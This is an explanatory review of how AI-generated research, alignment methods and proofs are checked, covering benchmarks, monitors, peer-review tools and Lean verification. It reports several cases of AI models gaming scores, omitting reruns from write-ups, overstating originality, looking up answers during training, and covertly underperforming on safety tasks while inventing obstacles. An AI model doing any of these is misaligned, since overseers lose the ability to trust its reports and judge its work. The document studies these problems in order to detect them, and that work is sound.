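The study also compared the agents with people, using 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

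This comparison favours the agents, because they saw a score after every attempt. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down a method but could not revise it after seeing a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's general abilities, though some of those ideas might have needed only one round of corrections.

Chen and colleagues pointed out that the agents' result is also biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 methods per failure. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore took the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

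### Safeguards and what they took to build

Several features of the August experiment addressed weaknesses that the April one had exposed.

| Weakness in April | Safeguard in August | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Agents submitted predictions and could learn about the answers from the scores. | Agents submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it on private questions. | A working test program for every benchmark, and computing time for each submission |
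| Agents developed their methods on a single dataset. | A method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. | Finding and validating several different benchmarks for each failure |
| Agents could optimise against the test set. | Agents had no access to the held-out benchmark, and nobody used the audits of the small models to select methods. | An extra benchmark and a set of audit instructions for each failure |
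| Agents found shortcuts that bypassed the problem. | An AI monitor read the code before training and rejected forbidden methods. | Written rules, and a review of every proposal |

The agents also had to describe each method before seeing its results. A second monitor compared the description with the code, so an agent could not invent a reason for its success afterwards.

Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that using several benchmarks helped. When they let agents optimise a single prompt injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on it. On two benchmarks that the agents had not optimised, the method closed 2.0% of the distance on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses disguised harmful requests. Each team raised its score on its own benchmark, but on average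 the winning methods made almost no difference on the other tests.

After the main runs, another monitor checked the records of all 1,601 proposed methods for signs of cheating and flagged 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

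The researchers didn't report how much work all this preparation took, but part of it can be estimated. They inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. With four to six benchmarks per failure, including the held-out one, that makes 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. The benchmarks came from more than two dozen earlier papers, whose authors had already done most of the work of defining terms such as "deception" in a way that a program can score.

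The check for side effects was weaker. A method failed only if a model's score on a test of general ability fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues said the check could rule out a collapse in ability but could not show that ability was unchanged. Confirming that nothing got worse would have taken more test questions and tests of many more abilities.

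In another test of the approach, on a much more capable model, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because the agent was optimising the audit score itself, this result is more like a benchmark score than like the independent audits of the small models.

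The experiments did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. They also covered only failures that someone had already described. A method that reduces ten known failures may not reduce an eleventh, and the agents had no score that would show this.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave agents a capabilities problem that also had a score but left more to judgement. Two models had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

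Epoch compared the results with a human invention that the models had not seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced this method, called *self-distillation policy optimization*. In ordinary training by reward, a model that writes a faulty program usually gets only a low score, which doesn't show where it went wrong. The new method also uses written feedback, such as an error message, to identify which parts of the attempt to change.

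OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while the technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training considerably. Epoch arrived at 15% by comparing scores after similar training times and counting only the part of the method that the task allowed.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups presented the methods as more original than they were, even though the models' written reasoning showed they had drawn on existing work.

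A good write-up in this test would have had to show that the score rose, that the new method caused the rise, and that the method was new. The first is easy to confirm. To confirm the second, a checker has to repeat the training with and without the method, enough times to average out chance variation. To confirm the third, the checker has to support the claim that nobody else has published the method. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

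The experiment covered only one problem and one human method, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general. Epoch also tried newer models, but their training data probably included the human paper, so the test no longer measured whether a model could make the discovery itself. Epoch would need a new unpublished method to measure that. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning it in its write-up. None of the newer models fully solved the task.

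More recent models still had trouble with less clearly defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that Epoch tested on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

### Papers graded by people who knew the question

For some research questions, nobody can specify in advance how to score the answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments, and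 had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers on a scale of 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all their technical problems without help. They had also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers first tried, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Neither agent changed its approach much after that.

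The agent working on the detector first tried to show that one could work, which anyone could have checked by testing the detector on new data. After six attempts failed, it argued instead that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The second claim is much harder to support, because six failed attempts are weak evidence about methods nobody has tried.

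The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same problems as the human experts. One pointed out, for example, that six failed statistics did not establish the paper's general conclusion. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, although one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts.

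Kirgis and colleagues saw this as a sign of a gap between generating and verifying research, since the AI reviewers could recognise that a paper was inadequate even though the agents could not write a better one. They added that they could not establish how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and ruling that out would have required also giving the reviewers some good papers on the same questions.

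The human check was expensive. Kirgis and colleagues wrote that grading in this depth takes experts days, and their graders had already spent months on the same questions. Two eight-hour days of grading would cost $2,400 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, while each agent spent less than half of the $3,000 it had for model use. Experiments added to the cost of producing the papers, but the expert's time could easily have been a large part of the total.

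Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published most of their materials so that others could judge, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Both papers were plainly poor, so the experiment can't show whether these experts would have caught a subtle error in a convincing paper.

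### Work below a model's ability

A score can expose an agent that overstates its results, but it is much less useful for detecting one that does less than it could. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports a case of this. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing some safety research. To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research.

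The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

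The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. A refusal would also have been easy to notice, whereas incomplete work looks the same whether the problem was too hard or the model held back.

OpenAI could detect the difference only because it had two versions of each task to compare. Even with two versions, a checker needs about 490 graded items in each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, if the true rates are 10% and 16% and the items are independent. A company that gives an agent a single safety project has no second version, so it can't tell from the result alone how much better the agent could have done.

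A perfectly reliable score can show that an agent's method works, whatever the agent's motives were. But a low score, even a reliable one, is weak evidence that the agent could not have done better. Similarly, an agent's report that an approach to alignment failed is weak evidence that the approach cannot work, and a company that relies on the report might abandon an approach that would have worked.

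### Paying for the measurement

Checking was cheap in these experiments where someone had prepared a measurement, and preparing it was part of the cost. If the same measurement serves many claims, the average cost of checking each one is

(cost of preparation / number of claims) + cost of each check

Suppose, for illustration, that preparing the August experiment took 1,000 hours of human work. Spread over 1,601 proposed methods, that is about 37 minutes each. Checking only one method would have required most of the same benchmarks, and the whole 1,000 hours would have counted towards it. Answers to open-ended questions take a lot of work to check partly because each question needs its own preparation. The graders' months of work on their own papers prepared them to judge one agent's answer, but would not help much with a paper on a different subject.

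None of these experiments measured how much work it takes to check a claim to a stated error rate. They also used different models, budgets and problems, so comparing them cannot show how much of the agents' success was due to having a good metric. The agents that improved alignment benchmarks had short training runs and could try hundreds of ideas, which would have helped them even if checking had taken more work.

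A benchmark also becomes less useful once models score nearly perfectly on it, and a held-out test stops being held out when researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems, with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test would then take days too, even if someone could read the final score quickly.

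## How well people and models catch errors in research

An easy check is useful only if it catches errors without raising too many false alarms. Researchers measure this with recall, the share of the errors that a checker finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are right. A reviewer who objects to every sentence has perfect recall but very low precision, and someone then has to work through all the objections.

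### Judging one answer and choosing among eight

Language models can often recognise a correct fact before they can state it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they asked each model to name the cure, and separately to say whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge proposed cures first. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the ability to name the cure collapsed, while the ability to judge proposed cures declined more slowly.

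The models could also accept wrong answers. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. A model trained this way could confirm an outdated result that it would no longer give itself.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) tested whether models can pick out their own correct answers. Two models attempted 86 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model answered every problem eight times and then chose one of its answers. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its eight for 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a correct one for only 36 (41.9%).

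The two findings are compatible because the studies compared a model's judgement with different baselines. Davidson and colleagues compared judging an answer with producing one. Jain compared a model's choice with that of a perfect judge, who would pick a correct answer whenever there was one. GPT-5.4-mini fell well short of that standard but still did better by choosing than by answering once. Jain reported that choosing recovered 36% of the possible gain over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time.

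Choosing among several answers also takes more reliable judgement than assessing one. Suppose a model accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On an even mix of the two, it is right 85% of the time. But if it judges one correct answer and seven wrong ones, it will accept 1.4 wrong answers on average, and a random pick from the answers it accepts will be correct about 47% of the time. The model may also find the wrong answers unusually convincing, since it produced them itself.

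A second model can choose instead. In Jain's test, a stronger model from another family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. The test had 86 problems, so these changes amount to three and two problems respectively, which is weak evidence that a checker must be at least as capable as the producer.

In 2023, researchers described a similar mismatch, the "generative AI paradox," in which models could produce expert-level work but often failed questions about it. Ma (2026) likewise argued in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that improvements in producing research do not automatically bring equal improvements in checking it.

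### Errors that authors have admitted

Someone checking a competition problem has one answer to judge, while someone checking a research paper has to work out which of its many claims might be wrong.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors. The original authors had acknowledged these errors, and each was serious enough for a correction or a retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, so a reader would have to check about 16 warnings to find one known error.

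The precision figure is probably too low, because it counts every warning about an error outside the list of 91 as false. Published papers can contain many more mistakes than anyone has reported, though Son and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models had found genuine errors outside the list. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. That is more than four mistakes per paper, but only 86 of them were judged substantive. A benchmark that listed one known error per paper would have counted most of these correct warnings as false.

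Newer models do much better on at least part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on SPOT's 29 faulty equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. The model found 16 (55.2%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool found 26 (89.7%) with the same model, by dividing each paper into parts and using more computing on the harder ones.

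The 21.1% and 89.7% scores are not directly comparable. The earlier figure covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found even in four attempts. o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The new scores measure only recall, not how many false warnings a reader would have to reject.

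### Errors that researchers planted

Papers with admitted errors are scarce, and they may contain other errors that nobody has noticed. Researchers can instead plant errors in good papers, so they know where the errors are. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) created 713 test cases, each with an error that undermined a key claim of a peer-reviewed paper. The best of five models, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

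Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and slightly misquoted numbers to an abstract that contradicted the paper. In the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of the errors. With only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 63.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 43.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.1%. Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%.

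Claude Code can run programs and download papers, but in the astrophysics test it never looked up a cited paper, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors. A system designed to always read the cited papers found 46.7%. On the machine learning papers, this required reading gave no advantage, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the same systems on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the warnings were clearly false. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest recall on machine learning papers, and 9 of its 69 warnings on those papers (13%) were false. Objections to the mathematics were far less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 67% of those about machine learning papers were false. AI judges decided whether many of these warnings and objections were false,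 and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information that a careful reviewer would ask for. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. Misleading AI research can omit information in the same way, as when GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeated training runs out of its write-up for Epoch AI.

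Litvak's results also show that different models miss different errors, so several checkers can be better than one. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), only 32% of the errors found by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or a group of cheaper models were found by all three. But combining checkers also combines their false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and nobody measured how many were wrong.

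A planted error is usually in one place, whereas a weak research design may contain no false sentences. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise research proposals that conference reviewers had given low scores for soundness. The models rated 67.2% of these proposals from 2022 as sound, and 78.3% of those from 2026. In some cases they seemed to notice the weaknesses but give them too little weight. The NeurIPS experiments showed that reviewers' scores are noisy, so some of the proposals may have been better than their scores suggested.

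### Comparing an agent's paper with its files

AI agents leave behind code, logs and data that a checker can compare with their papers. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for 75 papers from five automated research systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems design.

The audit reran the submitted program and compared the result with the score in the paper, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched academic databases for every reference, and compared the method in the paper with the code.

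| System | Scores that matched on rerunning | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
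| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some failures had innocent causes. Meng and colleagues traced most of the Sakana system's rule-breaking to a mismatch between the system and the tasks, and several of AutoResearchClaw's programs failed to run because helper files were missing. Others were selective reporting. In one Sakana paper the reported score was 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version.

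People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged and looked at a sample of the verdicts from the fourth. This is good evidence that the audit's warnings were mostly right, but the share of failures it caught is unknown. It missed at least one violation because it used a majority vote, and only two of five AI judges noticed that a DeepScientist program exploited the scoring by rearranging data. ScientistOne's near-perfect record is also less impressive because the same team designed the system and the audit around the same standard. Even so, one ScientistOne paper described a solver guided by a language model when the submitted program did not use one.

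Numbers need a stricter check than references, because a reported number can appear in an agent's files and still be wrong. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to recent scientific work. People labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, and 211 of those numbers reported results. The agents' files supported 158 of the 211. Of the other 53, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. For example, one paper said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but in the agent's files 1.57 was a running time in seconds. After correcting for how they had picked the sample, the researchers estimated that such misplaced values made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

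The obvious automatic check is to search the result files for the reported number. This check accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many values that almost any number appears in them. When the researchers deliberately altered numbers, 87% of the altered ones still matched a value in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result file. It accepts the number only if this match is close enough, and closer than the matches for ten slightly different numbers in the same sentence. They compared the checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which they gave the most promising entries from the same files.

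| Check | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears somewhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |
| The number fits its context | 78 | 7 |

The strictest check has a precision of 92%, but its rejections are unreliable, since 80 of the 126 numbers it rejected had proper support. Treating those rejections as signs of misconduct would have led to more false accusations than correct ones. It is more practical to accept the numbers that pass the check and have a person review the rest.

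The benchmark's own AI judge passed 21 of 135 papers for integrity. The researchers ran a second AI judge on 30 of those papers, and it passed 12, while the first had passed six. Each judge's verdicts were highly consistent across repeated runs, so rerunning either judge would not have revealed the disagreement.

### What a clean partial check is worth

AI systems can produce claims faster than anyone can check them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that write complete papers for as little as $15 each, and one that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Readers of such papers will often check a few claims and, if those hold up, trust the rest.

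Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much such a check is worth. If a paper makes n claims, f of them are false, and a checker examines b claims at random, the chance that she misses every false claim is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

Suppose a paper makes 100 claims, two of them false, and a checker examines ten at random. She skips the first false claim with probability 90/100 and, if she does, skips the second with probability 89/99. The paper therefore passes with a probability of about 81%.

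The checker wants to know how likely a paper that passes is to be free of errors. Suppose half of the papers from some source have no false claims and half have two. Out of 100 papers, all 50 clean ones pass, but so do about 40 of the others. Passing therefore raises the probability that a paper is clean only from 50% to 55%. She would have to check 50 of each paper's 100 claims to raise it to 80%, and 67 to raise it to 90%.

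A producer can weaken the check further by adding true claims. If the paper grows to 200 claims and still has two false ones, a check of ten claims misses both about 90% of the time. Reaching 80% confidence then takes 100 checks instead of 50. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern with claims from two fact-checking datasets, but they used the datasets' labels instead of a checker, so the experiment mainly tested the arithmetic.

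The model assumes that the checker is always right about the claims she examines. If she catches only 60% of the false claims she examines, the paper with 100 claims passes about 88% of the time. Even if she checks all 100, the paper still passes 16% of the time, because she can miss both errors.

But she doesn't have to choose claims at random. Suppose the paper's conclusion rests on only 20 of its 100 claims, and both false claims are among them. If she checks ten of those 20, the paper passes only 24% of the time. But she has to know which claims matter, and a paper written as continuous prose may not make that clear. Ma proposed that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, showing which evidence and assumptions support each claim, and built a prototype. The author would make the blueprint once, and every later checker could use it.

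### People checking with AI help

Early evidence that AI can help people find errors came from texts much shorter than research papers. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model.

More recent evidence comes from authors who checked their own papers. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two 2026 conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. It reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Jayaram and colleagues then surveyed the authors:

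| Authors who said that | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| the tool found a significant gap in their theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| they ran new experiments because of it | not reported | 31% |
| its feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| they would use it again | 97% | 92.1% |

A gap counted as significant if it took more than an hour to fix. One author reported a bug that had gone unnoticed for months, and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

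The tool found real errors that authors had missed. There was no comparison group working without it, so the results don't measure how many more errors people find with its help. There were also fewer than one response for every five papers, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply.

More than a third of the respondents did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet almost all respondents wanted to use the tool again. Authors can probably dismiss a mistaken objection quickly because they know their own proof. An outside reviewer might need hours to show that the same objection is wrong, so low precision would take up much more of her time. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model raises ten possible issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one, so a person may have to look through about 100 issues to find it.

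Assistance can also narrow what people look for. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. A person who only goes through its warnings can find at most that 60%. If she also reads the paper being checked and notices half of what the checker missed, together they find 80%, but she does much of the work the checker was supposed to save.

### Training against the check

The tests with planted errors measured what share of a fixed set of mistakes checkers caught, but a producer can get past an imperfect checker by trying again. If a check rejects 90% of flawed papers and the producer submits 20 flawed versions, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the outcomes are independent. In training, the producer makes many thousands of attempts and learns from the ones that succeed.

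In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, studied coding agents. During training, an agent received a reward if its changes to a program passed a set of tests. The tests showed whether the final code worked but not how the agent had arrived at it. In 4.3% of attempts, agents looked up the published solution to the problem. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training rewarded looking up the answer.

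The team added a monitor that read each agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts and added any other shortcuts it found to the monitor's list. The table gives the average results on three coding benchmarks.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
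| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Someone who looked only at the test results would have picked the first model, although it solved far fewer problems honestly. Without the monitor, the test score could stay high late in training while the rate of honest solutions fell sharply. Anthropic's automated researchers also gamed their score, but here the gaming became a habit that persisted after training. The monitor's figures may overstate the rate of honest solutions, because the same kind of monitor was used both to shape the training and to count the shortcuts afterwards, and any shortcut it could not recognise would count as an honest solution.

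The team found another example when AI judges scored web pages from their code and screenshots. Models learned to write increasingly long code, which raised their scores. This did not happen with a judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a browser, because longer code does not by itself make a page work better.

A judge could also be good enough to decide which model is better on average, yet be a poor guide to whether a particular piece of work is good. The judges that worked from code and screenshots ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two models' pages.

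The Qwen Team concluded that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, and that developers have to keep improving the check along with the model. Its experiments covered only one company's coding models, so they cannot establish this in general. They do show that after training a model against a checker, a developer can no longer rely on the checker's recall as measured before training. The developer has to measure recall again on the new model's errors, which requires another way of finding them.

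## Mathematics and software, where checking can be mechanical

A developer who trains a model against an imperfect checker has to keep finding out what the checker misses. Mathematicians largely avoid this problem when they use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof by the same rules, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

Without such a program, people may be unable to check a long proof fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof for proof assistants, which took until 2014.

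### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first writes the statement that if a = 2i and b = 2j for some whole numbers i and j, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. In her proof, she chooses k = i + j and cites the rule that 2i + 2j = 2(i + j). The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, confirms that the rule has been proved, that it applies here, and that the result matches the statement. If she chooses k = i + j + 1 instead, the kernel rejects the proof.

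Nobody has to trust the person or AI system that found the proof. As Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, an error in the proof-search program can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass, which is soundness in the strict sense.

Mechanical proof checking depends on the kernel having no exploitable bugs. Lean has had one soundness bug and could have more, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A model trained to get proofs accepted might find such a bug, so it helps to check important proofs with a second, independently written kernel. Software can run this second check and the two others a proof needs: that it contains no "sorry", the keyword for a step the author has left out, and that it adds no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

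Once Lean has checked a proof, a reader still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the intended theorem. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten new results with Lean proofs. OpenAI estimates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model used about $2,000 worth of tokens to find all ten solutions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who relies on Lean has to study twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument.

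### What people still had to check

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. A version in Lean, which a computer can check, was ready the next day, 杨 reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), and OpenAI published the proof in both forms on 26 October. Few mathematicians used to translate their proofs into Lean because it took so much work, but now whoever produces a proof can supply a machine-checkable version almost at once.

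OpenAI called such manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. One group examined a computer-checked proof, which OpenAI announced the same day, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, accepted the proof in November.

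The committee spent little of that time on the proof's logic, which a computer had already checked. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

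Lean could not have found either problem. The weaker theorem was true and its proof valid, but the theorem was not quite the one OpenAI had announced. The committee had to know the history of the field to judge the credit.

A theorem's formal statement can be much easier to read than its proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, fits in a few lines of Lean, and mathematicians had added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, years before anyone had a proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The proof takes 17 million lines of Lean, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof after computer checks, News Made Clear reported in *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann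 hypothesis proof* (2026). But nobody has yet written a complete explanation that people can follow.

Mathematicians want such explanations because they hope to reuse the ideas in a proof. The complexity theorist Henry Yuen read one of OpenAI's proofs in his own specialty and wrote, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, that the Lean version gave him no understanding. The written version covered routine preparation at length and introduced the crucial step deep in the paper without comment. A reader who wants to extend the method has to reconstruct the idea herself, though one who only needs to know that the theorem is true can ignore this problem.

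Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did this kind of work for their readers. On 23 November they posted a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. In the November post where he put odds on P ≠ NP, Aaronson quoted their statement that AI had generated the main ideas. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

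Since the 1990s, computer scientists have known how to check in linear time whether a given network is the cheapest, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the input. Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm now finds the cheapest network in linear time too, without using random choices. For this problem, finding a solution is thus harder than checking one by at most a constant factor.

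### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe the problem the Yang–Mills committee ran into by distinguishing the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what a computer runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted". A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it can't show that the artefact matches the claim.

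To illustrate this, they checked the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is false if 0.37 is an exact value and true if it is rounded to two decimals. Their software detected the ambiguity and ran both versions. Lean proved the exact version false and the rounded one true in a single 19-second run, but only the author can say which version she meant.

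A mistranslation can also turn a meaningless claim into an accepted theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an example that goes as follows:

1. An author defines n as the smallest natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. She sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
2. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. So r doesn't exist either, and the claim is about nothing.
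3. An AI system translates the definition using Lean's function for the smallest member of a set. When the set is empty, this function returns 0 by default.
4. In Lean, n is now 0 and r is 1. The equation becomes 4 = 4, and Lean accepts the proof.

Lean would also accept a proof that n = 0. Someone who translated this back into the author's words would conclude that x + y = 0 has no solution, which is false because x and y can both be 0. Accepting the proof would not be an error, because the formal statement is true of the function the AI system used.

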